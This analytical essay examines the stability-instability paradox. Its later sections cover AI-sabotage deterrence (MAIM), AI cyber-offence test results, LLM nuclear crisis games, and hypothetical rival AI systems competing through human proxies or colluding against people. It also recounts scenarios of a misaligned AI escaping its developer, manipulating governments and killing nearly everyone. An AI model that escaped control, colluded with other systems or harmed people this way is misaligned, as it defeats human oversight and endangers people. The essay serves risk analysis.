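It is hard to know how much Russian nuclear weapons restrained NATO, because the alliance had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine and sending weapons was much cheaper than fighting. Russia's restraint toward supply bases in Poland is easier to interpret. A missile fired at a Polish warehouse costs Russia no more than one fired at a Ukrainian warehouse, so saving money cannot be the reason. Russia must expect a worse response to a strike on Poland, although NATO's conventional forces alone might explain that expectation.

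Neither side was close to winning in late 2026. Cole (2026) reported in *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted* that the front line had barely moved between May and November, though Russia had a net loss of territory in September and October. Talks in Abu Dhabi in November produced a large prisoner exchange but left the two sides deadlocked over Russia's demand that Ukraine withdraw from the Donbas, its eastern industrial region. Fenbert (2026) reported in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* that European, Ukrainian and American officials met in early December to agree on a position before further talks with Russia.

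### Attacks inside NATO countries

Russia appears to be sabotaging Ukraine's suppliers rather than bombing them. The risk intelligence firm Dragonfly counted 194 incidents potentially linked to Russia in Europe in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 177 in all of 2024 and 59 in 2023 (Cole, 2026, *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*). Since June, half of the suspected sabotage has targeted military sites or the defence industry, up from less than a tenth before. Arsonists attacked firms in Poland, Estonia, France and Slovakia that supply Ukraine.

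These figures overstate the number of deliberate attacks, because stray military drones from the war account for more than a third of this year's incidents. Russia denies waging hybrid war, another name for grey-zone conflict.

Russian officers carried out 64 per cent of the incidents before 2022, but have carried out fewer than one in ten since 2024. Local criminals and people recruited online now carry out most of them. This makes Russia's role easier to deny, but Moscow also had little choice, because after the invasion European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover.

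Some recent incidents are harder to keep below the threshold. On 20 November 2026 three Russian cruise missiles hit south-eastern Poland, close to an allied military exercise, according to Ljunggren's *Russia Launching Near-Daily Attacks Across Europe* (2026). The allies were practising for a possible postwar mission in Ukraine. Poland's prime minister calls the incident a likely provocation in PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, judged it deliberate, according to NV's *Kremlin seeks to normalize attacks* (2026).

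If the missile incident in Poland was deliberate, Russia has come close to openly attacking NATO in a way it could still call a mistake. NATO decided to send an early-warning aircraft to Poland. On 1 December, ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026) described the allies as still struggling to agree on a response.

CEPA, a research institute that has studied Russia's campaign in Europe, concludes that deterrence has failed. Gannon and colleagues would probably call the same campaign a partial success, because Russia is burning factories when it could have bombed them. They differ mostly because CEPA compares the campaign with peace, while Gannon and colleagues compare it with open war.

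The trend is more worrying than either label suggests. NATO's formal promise to defend Poland and Estonia was the same in 2026 as in 2023, but attacks became much more common. Henry Wilkinson, Dragonfly's chief intelligence officer, thinks Russia is escalating away from the battlefield because the war in Ukraine is going badly. Ljunggren's view, which is compatible with Wilkinson's, is that Russia will keep pushing until it meets resistance and has not met any yet.

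If Russia uses sabotage mainly because it is easy and carries little risk, guards and arrests should reduce it. The Baltic states have made 89 arrests for 100 incidents since 2022, while Germany, France and Britain together have made 69 for 210. Part of the gap is due to the kinds of incident each group faced, since drone, ship and cyber incidents have not led to arrests. But if Russia is already holding back from something worse, better guards alone could tempt it to go further. Gannon and colleagues therefore recommend strengthening defences at every level of conflict at once.

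NATO has never defined how much sabotage would count as an armed attack under Article 5, its promise that an attack on one member is an attack on all. Schelling's argument about leaving something to chance suggests that this uncertainty might make Russia cautious, but it also means that Russia can find the limit only by testing it. Dragonfly gives a 40 per cent chance to its most likely scenario for 2027, in which frequent low-level sabotage continues without direct military escalation, and a 25 per cent chance to one in which sabotage provokes a European response, including cyber attacks on Russia.

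### North Korea's attacks in 2010

North Korea has denied some attacks and carried out others openly. It never admitted firing the torpedo that sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* in March 2010. That November its artillery shelled Yeonpyeong, a South Korean island near the disputed sea border, and killed two marines and two civilians. South Korea fired back, but neither attack led to war. Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, later wrote that Washington had talked South Korea out of a much stronger response involving aircraft.

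The attacks look like a case of the paradox, but North Korea's nuclear arsenal was still tiny, and the older threat of conventional war probably did more to restrain South Korea. Its capital, Seoul, lies within range of North Korean artillery, so a wider war could have killed huge numbers of people even without nuclear weapons.

North Korea was also making attacks like these long before it had the bomb. In 1969 it shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people. Lin-Greenberg cites this to show how crew deaths raise tension, because the United States responded with a large military mobilisation. But President Nixon did not order a strike. All three crewed-aircraft teams in Lin-Greenberg's game proposed a strike after only four deaths, so players in a short game may be readier to use force than a real president.

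### Taiwan and the rivals' vital interests

Litwak sees the great powers competing over vital interests in Taiwan, as in Ukraine. Leaders will take larger risks for something vital, so the old ceiling on conflict may be less reliable. According to CISAC's summary, he also thinks China has become a nuclear peer of the United States and Russia while arms control has eroded.

Hiim and Tunsjø consider limited war more likely in East Asia than it was in Cold War Europe, and they warn that it might lead to limited nuclear use. Geography helps explain why such a war might start. Tunsjø points out in an earlier article, *Another Long Peace?*, that the United States and China do not face each other on the same landmass. A defeat at sea would not open the way to an invasion of either country, so leaders might gamble that the fighting would stay limited.

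Tunsjø also argues that the United States relied heavily on nuclear weapons in Europe early in the Cold War, which made the threat of nuclear war believable. In East Asia, it can maintain the regional balance of power without fighting the Chinese army on the mainland, so it has less need to threaten nuclear war. Chinese and American leaders may therefore fear a naval battle less than Cold War leaders feared a tank battle in Germany.

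In an interview with The Diplomat (2019), Tunsjø said the most likely war would be limited to the sea, with no invasion of China, the United States or its allies. He still expected devastating attacks on both sides' military infrastructure. Such a war could be enormous and still count as limited under Kapur's definition.

Taiwan fits this pattern less well than a disputed reef does. About 23 million people live there, and a war for the island would decide who governs them, so neither Beijing nor Taipei could treat defeat as a minor loss. Stares, of the Council on Foreign Relations (an American think tank), expects a conflict over Taiwan to draw in other countries, spread geographically and intensify.

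*Counterforce Dilemmas and the Risk of Nuclear War in East Asia* is more hopeful, because rivals who meet at sea and in the air pose less of a threat to each other's existence, though it adds that long-range precision weapons could weaken this protection. It also discusses the danger of entanglement, in which conventional and nuclear forces share bases or command systems. An American strike meant to blind China's conventional missiles might then also blind its nuclear ones.

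Hiim and Tunsjø and their critics therefore disagree less than they seem to. Leaders who believe a war will stay limited are more likely to start one, and that war would test whether they were right. No two nuclear powers have fought a large naval war, so nobody knows how far one would escalate.

For now, China uses pressure short of war against Taiwan. Lawfare finds that this campaign has been more sustained than Russia's air incursions into NATO countries and has gradually grown in scope and intensity, both at sea and in the air. China also wants to take control of Taiwan, whereas Russia's incursions are not an attempt to annex NATO territory. The model of Gannon and colleagues suggests that if Taiwan became good at resisting this pressure but China did not become more afraid of a war, Beijing might find a blockade or an invasion more attractive.

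Tunsjø expects the rivalry in East Asia to make the rest of the world calmer, because the United States and China will be too busy there to fight many proxy wars elsewhere. During the Cold War, by contrast, the centre was stable while the periphery was violent. If he is right, conflict moved to the Third World partly because of where the superpowers' main front was, and nuclear weapons alone would not cause the same shift again.

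### Smaller wars as testing grounds

The periphery has not become calmer so far. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since the series began in 1946. The paper argues that small wars, which the outward version of the paradox treats as a safer outlet for great-power rivalry, could also make a great-power war more likely, especially as military AI improves.

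Smaller wars show which AI-enabled weapons work in combat, and other countries then copy them. Kempkey and colleagues write that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are already exchanging military knowledge. A government that sees a rival's new weapon succeed has a reason to speed up its own programme, perhaps with less testing. Local wars can also bring great powers close together. Kempkey and colleagues count six outside states involved in the war in Sudan, with Russian and American naval forces operating near each other.

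They model the direct route to a great-power war by multiplying the number of smaller wars by the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that efforts to calm the crisis fail. If there were 60 smaller wars and these chances were 10, 5 and 10 per cent, the expected number of great-power wars would be 0.03. If the chance that efforts to calm the crisis fail rose to 20 per cent, the expected number would double to 0.06 with the same number of smaller wars.

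AI could make proxy wars harder to contain by leaving leaders less time to think. No Cold War proxy war became a direct war between the superpowers, but Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to careful and sometimes barely successful crisis management. Leaders had hours to decide, could talk to each other directly, and could distance themselves from what their proxies did. Autonomous weapons and fake videos could weaken all these safeguards, though AI might also help governments verify what is happening and manage a crisis.

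The evidence that fighting methods spread is stronger for drones than for AI. Drug cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. Later reports said that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn drone warfare, but attacks rose before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge this and add that so far human skill has spread but knowledge of AI has not.

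They conclude that researchers should not assume smaller wars are a much less important source of catastrophe than great-power wars. They estimate only the probability that a risk would rise, not by how much, and they don't estimate the direct risk of great-power war. Their argument is therefore a good reason to study smaller wars, but it cannot show how the two dangers compare in size. It also depends on small states and armed groups getting access to very capable AI. The most speculative danger they discuss is that a government under pressure in a smaller war would rush to deploy an AI system before it could reliably control it.

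## Could AI systems deter one another?

The stability-instability paradox applies only to rivals that reliably deter each other from all-out war. Ardia arms a militia instead of invading because neither it nor its rival can disarm the other. Rivals with advanced AI may never reach that stability, in which case the main danger would be a large war rather than a series of small ones.

States might deter each other from building or using powerful AI, with human leaders still making the threats. AI systems that pursue their own aims, and aren't simply tools of a state or company, might also deter one another directly. This second possibility is much more speculative and raises problems that states don't have.

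### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will deter each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance through AI. Its main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Belmar has a reason to stop Ardia from building one, because Belmar could end up at Ardia's mercy if Ardia keeps control of it, and both countries are in danger if Ardia loses control.

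Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They describe a ladder of possible attacks. Belmar could begin by spying on the project, then secretly tamper with its training data so that the finished system performs badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that control cooling or power at Ardia's data centres. Missile strikes on the data centres come next, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

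"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because large data centres are hard to protect. No defence can currently stop a hypersonic missile from hitting one above ground. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and saboteurs could interfere during construction.

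MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. Belmar's submarines deter Ardia because they can punish it after an attack, but sabotage has to work before Ardia finishes its project. If Belmar isn't sure how close Ardia is to finishing, it has a reason to attack early, and strategic stability is supposed to remove that kind of pressure.

MAIM would also leave the nuclear balance in place. Belmar could hack Ardia's data centres partly because Ardia would not start a nuclear war over a ruined training run. If the scheme worked as intended, we might therefore see frequent sabotage and no major war, as the stability-instability paradox predicts.

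### If sabotage stops working

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM has an advantage over an AI race because mutual deterrence slows both sides down. But it points out that better surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Belmar would have to choose between bombing Ardia and accepting its lead.

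It is also hard to say what would justify an attack. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test, but a data centre training a dangerous system may look much like one serving ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this and want rivals to allow inspections. In a proposal they call speculative, AI inspectors could examine the code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules, without revealing its secrets.

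Destroying a data centre during training can set a project back by months, but once the system exists, Ardia can store copies of it in many places. MAIM therefore works best while building advanced AI still requires a few enormous facilities. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, but hope it would give states time to agree on ways to check each other's projects.

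### AI and the nuclear second strike

AI could also upset the nuclear balance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or produce missile defences good enough to stop retaliation. Any of these could make a secure arsenal vulnerable to a first strike again.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from a claim made by people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. To have that advantage over a nuclear power, they reason, a country would need to undermine that power's ability to retaliate. A rival that expected this would have strong grounds to attack the project before it was finished. It might try a limited attack, using cyber operations or conventional weapons, and gamble that the war would stay small.

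Suppose Belmar thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Ardia's AI project will let Ardia disarm it, which Belmar would count as a loss of 1,000. The expected loss from waiting is then 100. Attacking the data centres carries a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, also a loss of 1,000, so the expected loss from attacking is 50 and Belmar attacks. If Belmar puts the chance of being disarmed at only 2 per cent, the expected loss from waiting falls to 20 and Belmar holds back.

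Hendrycks and colleagues want to make such attacks less likely to escalate by clarifying the escalation ladder in advance and building data centres far from cities. If those measures cut the chance of nuclear war from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected loss from an attack would be only 10, and Belmar would attack even in the second case. That makes its threat more believable, so Ardia might never start the project. But if Ardia starts it anyway, an attack is more likely than before.

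Katzke and Futerman identify three conditions under which a race could avoid a serious risk of war: rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do, the leader keeps its progress secret, or the rivals think they can still win. They consider the first inconsistent with the case for racing and the second unlikely, because such a project would need so much equipment and electricity. The third requires a very close race, which would leave little time for safety work. They conclude that states should prefer mutual restraint, as long as each can verify that the others are holding back.

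Their argument is conditional, because they assume that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence and don't try to show it. Defeating deterrence would be technically demanding. Suppose Belmar has thirty missiles on separate trucks, and AI gives Ardia a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, Ardia has only about a one in five chance of destroying all thirty. To be 94.5 per cent sure of destroying them all, roughly the level at which Ardia's behaviour began to change in the Kroenig-Trager example, it would need a 99.8 per cent chance against each truck.

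The outcomes might not be independent, since one new tracking method could expose every truck at once. Belmar could also use AI, perhaps to create decoys. If AI improves gradually, Belmar has time to respond to each new threat to its missiles. A sudden leap is more dangerous, and even a false belief that one is coming could lead Belmar to attack.

### What independent AI systems would need

Suppose two independent AI systems, Alder and Birch, want control of the same resources, and each can attack the other's computers. To deter each other, they would need rough equivalents of the things that make nuclear deterrence work.

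| Requirement | What could make it easier for software than for a state | What could make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving an attack | Copies are cheap and can be kept in many countries | Copies need chips and electricity, and may share a flaw |
| Retaliating | A cyberattack needs no army and can cost very little | The target may fix the weakness first |
| Identifying the attacker | Computers can record what happens on them in detail | Attackers can imitate or build on each other's work |
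| Known red lines | Inspectors might be able to examine a system's code | There are no borders or uniforms to mark a limit |
| Rough parity | The weaker side can steal or copy a better model | One new model can create a large gap |

Survival looks like the easiest requirement because an AI system, unlike a capital city, can be copied, although identical copies may all have the same security flaw. Alder could keep copies of itself in ten data centres. If each copy had a 10 per cent chance of surviving an attack, and their fates were independent, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one survived. If one method of attack worked against either all of them or none, that chance would be only 10 per cent.

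A surviving copy also can't retaliate without computers to run on. Most of the computing power used for AI sits in large data centres, and few companies can make the most advanced chips. Birch could therefore remove Alder's power to act even if Alder's files survived on a thousand hard drives. Wohlstetter likewise counted surviving the attack as only one of his six hurdles.

Birch would also need to know what Alder doesn't want to lose. We can usually assume a government values its cities and its own survival. But an AI system might care about its copies only because they serve some further aim, or might not mind being replaced by a system with the same aim. Destroying its hardware would then be a weak punishment unless doing so also set back that aim, and Birch might not know what the aim was.

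However, software could make some threats more believable. A president may see no point in retaliating once the country is in ruins, but Birch could set up a program in advance to retaliate automatically. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave people less control. Automation could also start a war after a false alarm.

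### How strong is offence?

The best recent evidence on AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest practice network AISI had built. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier practice networks, it had no weakness planted for the models to find.

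AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The models began with a connection to it but no passwords for its main systems, and had to gain administrative control of the part used for research. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, though its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

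Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that the test network had automatic protection on individual computers, but no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services. An independent AI system watching its own computers around the clock would be harder to break into.

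Tests on real software and hardware show more limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, the model succeeded on 39 per cent of hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category.

These results make it plausible that Birch could do serious damage to Alder using few resources. But Alder could do the same to Birch, and might do it first. Easy attacks help to stabilise the rivalry only if each side could still retaliate after being attacked. Otherwise both are in the position Belmar was in originally, when its powerful missiles sat in the open and it was strongly tempted to fire them early.

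Cyber threats are also harder to display than missiles. A government can parade a missile through its capital without making it less effective. If Birch proved that it could enter Alder's computers, Alder would learn where to look for the weakness and might fix it. Birch would have to keep its best attacks secret, which would make them less useful for deterrence.

### Attribution, red lines and parity

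Birch can deter Alder only if Alder thinks Birch might identify it as the attacker. Suppose an attack would gain Alder 4 units, and Birch would identify Alder 40 per cent of the time. To deter Alder, the punishment has to exceed 10 units, because 40 per cent of 10 is 4. If several other AI systems could have carried out the attack, Birch might also punish the wrong one, and a third system could try to provoke a fight between two of its rivals.

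Attribution may get harder as AI systems carry out more attacks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a test in which one AI model used the progress another model had already made in breaking into a system. Investigators of such an attack could find traces of both models. Better AI might also improve the investigators' work, so attribution could become harder or easier overall.

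Red lines can be unclear even when everyone knows who did what. Schelling expected enemies to stop at limits both could recognise, such as a border or a ban on regular soldiers. It is less clear where Alder and Birch would stop. Copying a rival's files might count as ordinary spying or as preparation for an attack, and buying most of the world's new chips as peaceful competition or as a siege. They could announce their limits in advance, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for states, and might even let inspectors examine their code. But either system could change its code after the inspection, and the inspectors might learn how to attack the system they examined.

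Rapid progress could upset any balance AI systems reached. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated 8 months. At the faster rate, a system six months behind the leader could handle tasks only about 40 per cent as long.

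The weaker side might catch up by copying a better model. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in cyber ability in 2025, and that the gap later narrowed. It warned that the narrowing might not continue after the most recent jumps. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy show how much difference a newer model can make.

A weaker side can deter a stronger one, as Belmar's thirty hidden missiles deterred Ardia. A lead becomes dangerous when it lets the stronger system find and disable all of the weaker one's copies. If Birch expects Alder to be able to do this in six months, Birch has a reason to attack now, and Alder has a reason to conceal its progress. Nuclear rivals have faced the same problem, but it usually developed over years.

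Software therefore has an advantage in making copies, and perhaps in making automatic threats believable. The other requirements, especially attribution and a lasting balance of ability, look harder to meet than they were for the superpowers. Two independent AI systems might deter each other for a while, but there is little reason to expect them to reach a nuclear-style stalemate by default.

### Language models in crisis games

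Researchers cannot observe independent AI systems deterring each other, but they have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. Payne describes two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

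Payne's own study used newer models and longer games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each model predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action, and then chose its actual action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

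| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

The percentages show how often each model did these things when it played. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because random accidents built into the game replaced its choice with a more extreme one.

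The models kept most conflicts below all-out nuclear war, but they escalated much further than human leaders have since 1945. This doesn't contradict Snyder's argument, because his lower levels of violence included limited nuclear use. Nuclear threats rarely worked, however. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

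The game's rules give a simpler explanation for much of this. On each turn, the side that acts more aggressively gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game, so a model that keeps making concessions will lose. A model can also win with a nuclear strike before its opponent has another turn, and the outcome counts as mutual destruction only if both choose all-out war at the same moment. The players therefore lack the secure second strike that the paradox requires.

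The instructions also encouraged risk-taking. They described one leader as unpredictable and dangerously tolerant of risk, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Accidents could only make an action more extreme, and they occurred in 86 per cent of the games. The games had two players and a single score for territory, so they couldn't show whether models would move a dangerous rivalry somewhere safer.

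Even with better rules, a language model playing a president has no cities, copies or long-term aims at stake. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding and that newer models may behave differently. By December 2026, OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. The results are therefore weak evidence of how AI systems would act in a real conflict, and even weaker evidence of how systems with their own aims would act.

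The games are more useful as a warning that a model's restraint in some conditions may not predict its behaviour in others. Against other models, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in its four games without a deadline, and it lost them all. In its eight games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effects of the two. But in two of the games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of backing down, and GPT-5.2 escalated sharply just afterwards.

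## Would deterrence among AI systems push their contests onto people?

Suppose that Alder and Birch, the two independent AI systems, deter each other because each has copies that would survive an attack and could retaliate. They still want the same resources, and people hold most of those resources today. Alder might compete with Birch by taking resources from people, or by working through people, because attacking Birch itself would be too dangerous.

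People would then be in the position of Cassa, the poor country where Ardia and Belmar each armed a faction, but deterrence alone would not put them there.

### Holders, proxies and hostages

People could be harmed because they hold something both systems are competing for, because they fight as a system's proxies, or because they are taken hostage. A safeguard against one of these harms may not protect against the others.

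Alder and Birch would need land, electricity and chips, as well as permits and court rulings from human institutions. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) warned that data centres, chip factories and raw materials could become flash points for conflict. If Birch runs on electricity from a dam, Alder could sabotage the dam or buy up its output for ten years, which might be legal. Either way, a town that depends on the dam loses its power, although neither system had any quarrel with the town.

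Alder could also pay people, persuade them or arm them. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a story set mostly in 2027, describes how this might work. A system called Agent-4, whose goals conflict with those of its makers, escapes from an American company and offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States wants to dominate them. It also helps criminal gangs, which makes some governments more eager to use it for policing. Later, Iranian drones hit an American company's data centre. The attack suits Agent-4, but Iran's government has its own reason for it, fear of American AI, just as the armed movements in Angola had their own reasons to fight.

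Alder could threaten people because Birch values them, even if they own nothing and do nothing useful. In the same story, Agent-4 and its ally Deep-2 threaten war against Elara-3, an American system that cares about people. They would probably lose, but they still obtain three-quarters of all space beyond Earth, because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths and would rather take a small share than risk losing everything.

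These roles might last for different lengths of time. People are useful as proxies only while machines can't do the same work as cheaply. The interviewer Luisa Rodriguez, summarizing a conversation with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, said that unskilled workers might build things while a superintelligence coaches them by phone, but only as a step towards an economy run by robots. But people could remain hostages for as long as any powerful system cared about them.

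### A rule for starting a contest

A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, shows what would have to be true for Alder to start a limited contest at people's expense. Alder starts one if this sum is above zero:

gain − direct cost − (escalation risk × loss from all-out conflict) − (weight on human harm × that harm)

The all-out conflict would be with Birch, and the weight measures how much Alder minds each unit of harm to people. Suppose the gain is 10, the direct cost is 2, the escalation risk is 0.5 per cent, the loss from all-out conflict is 1,000 and the harm to people is 50.

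| Case | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alder is indifferent to people (weight 0) | 10 − 2 − 5 − 0 | 3 |
| Alder gives human harm a weight of 0.1 | 10 − 2 − 5 − 5 | −2 |
| Weight 0, but the escalation risk is 1% | 10 − 2 − 10 − 0 | −2 |
| Weight 0, but people retaliate at a cost to Alder of 4 | 10 − 2 − 5 − 0 − 4 | −1 |

The contest begins only in the top row. With these invented numbers, little is needed to prevent it. A weight above 0.06, an escalation risk above 0.8 per cent or a loss to Alder of more than 3 from human retaliation would be enough.

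But the top row doesn't show that deterrence is to blame. To show that, we need to know what Alder would have done if it had little to fear from Birch. Suppose Alder could also attack Birch's data centres, with a gain of 30, a direct cost of 2 and a 5 per cent risk of escalation.

| Alder's option | If all-out conflict would cost it 100 | If all-out conflict would cost it 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Birch's data centres | 23 | −22 |
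| Compete at people's expense | 7.5 | 3 |

If Birch can barely retaliate, Alder does best by attacking it directly. Once Birch can do serious damage, a direct attack is no longer worthwhile, but competing in ways that harm people still is. If Alder has the resources for only one of these, deterrence has moved the harm from Birch to people. If it has the resources for both, it would have harmed people anyway, so deterrence has protected Birch without making people worse off.

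Deterrence also makes the contest at people's expense less attractive, because its result falls from 7.5 to 3. People are in more danger only if Alder turns to them as a substitute.

### Bargains between AI systems

Alder and Birch might not need a contest if they could agree on who gets the electricity. Fighting wastes resources, so both sides usually prefer some division to a fight. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give an example in which a war between people and AI systems destroys 20 per cent of everything, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 40 per cent to each side on average, so both do better under any agreement that gives each more than 40 per cent. The same arithmetic would apply to Alder and Birch.

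AI systems might be better than governments at finding such agreements. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, suggest that these systems could search through more possible solutions and monitor whether the parties keep their word. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to explore how powerful agents can settle into arrangements other than subjugation. People might not be powerful enough to benefit from such arrangements.

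Suppose people hold resources worth 40, and Alder and Birch could seize them together at a cost of 10. Each system would be 15 better off without fighting the other. European powers made similar bargains when they divided up land overseas. People could do better by negotiating, but perhaps not by much. They could hand over 30 and keep 10, which would leave the systems as well off as a seizure would. Negotiating gains people little if the other parties could take nearly everything without an agreement.

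Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome where one party could do better without making another worse off. By that definition, the surrender of 30 would not be a conflict. They discuss unwanted cooperation separately as collusion, which generally means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. A researcher who measured only conflict between AI systems might therefore count the case where people lost the most as a success.

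Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and pessimistic writer on the dangers of AI, expects this kind of outcome. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that twenty superintelligences with different aims would naturally cooperate with one another and not with humanity. He reasons that they could work out from each other's code whether a promise is binding, which people can't do reliably. He also doubts that people could use one system to check another, because if they asked Alder to inspect Birch's designs, Birch could offer Alder half the universe for approving them.

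*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* (If Anyone Builds It), which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, doubts that AI systems that respected one another's property would also respect ours. It notes that people gave dodos no property rights and, until fairly recently, often ignored the property of people from other cultures. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) raises a similar worry about the hope that many AI systems would restrain one another like the branches of the American government, since they might do so and still act as an unchecked government over people.

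People facing AI systems are more like conquered peoples than like dodos, because they can sign contracts and blow up chip factories. Conquered peoples could also negotiate and fight, and many lost their land anyway.

If Yudkowsky is right, people lose because the AI systems make peace, which is a different danger from displaced conflict. Alder and Birch would not need proxies. A policy that helped AI systems trust one another might prevent the proxy wars but make this second danger worse.

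His argument works only if the systems can verify each other's promises. Hammond and colleagues report that many results on this kind of mutual transparency are still theoretical. Alder would also have reason to hide its code, because Birch could search it for weaknesses. Most of a present-day AI system's code is billions of numbers set by training, which may not contain a readable promise.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, the story-form forecast that the AI Futures Project built on, American and Chinese AI systems get around this problem by jointly designing a successor, Consensus-1, to enforce a deal between them. Both governments believe they have a peace treaty. The systems reach their bargain peacefully, but Consensus-1 later kills nearly everyone because people hold land that is in the way of its expansion.

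*AI 2027 Response* doubts that the rival systems would agree to build a joint successor. A system's values are spread through its whole structure, so nobody may know how to extract them and put them into a successor. The rivals might prefer to fight, or to play something like Russian roulette, letting chance decide which of them is eliminated. If this objection is right, a joint successor is less likely, but people could also suffer in a fight between the systems.

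The AI Futures Project story relies on cruder guarantees at first. Governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, and human inspectors check that they have done so. People can take part in such an agreement because they can see that a building has no power without understanding any code. But most of the governments involved never learn that the treaty is also meant to enforce a division of space. Agent-4 and Deep-2 betray the Chinese government and the other authoritarian regimes that helped them, and those regimes eventually fall, having realised too late what the two systems had done.

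Bargaining could also fail for ordinary reasons. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, Salib says that some prizes cannot be shared, and that global dominance may have been one for the superpowers. He adds that bargaining can fail when the two sides have different estimates of who would win, but that uncertainty alone does not cause wars. The host, Daniel Filan, suggests that the superpowers might have learned each other's strength from proxy wars.

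If so, Alder and Birch might find a small contest useful even when the prize was worthless, because they could learn from the result how to divide something bigger, but people would bear the harm. Filan and Salib agree that careful tests of what AI systems can do might provide much of the same information more peacefully.

Early evidence on how well AI systems share resources is mixed at best. In an experiment described by Hammond and colleagues, 15 language models managed fishing grounds, pastures and pollution, and even the most advanced avoided collapse only 54 per cent of the time. Those models are at least two years old and had no long-term aims of their own, so the result is weak evidence about Alder and Birch. The experiment also had no outsiders who could lose from a successful agreement.

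### Would trade protect people?

Salib and Goldstein offer the most developed argument that people and AI systems could live in peace, though the war that concerns them is between people and AI systems whose goals differ from ours, rather than among AI systems. Under present law, a company owns its AI system and can shut it down or retrain it. A capable system therefore has a reason to resist, and the company has a reason to act before the system can do so. Each side does best by attacking, whatever it expects the other to do, even though both would be better off at peace.

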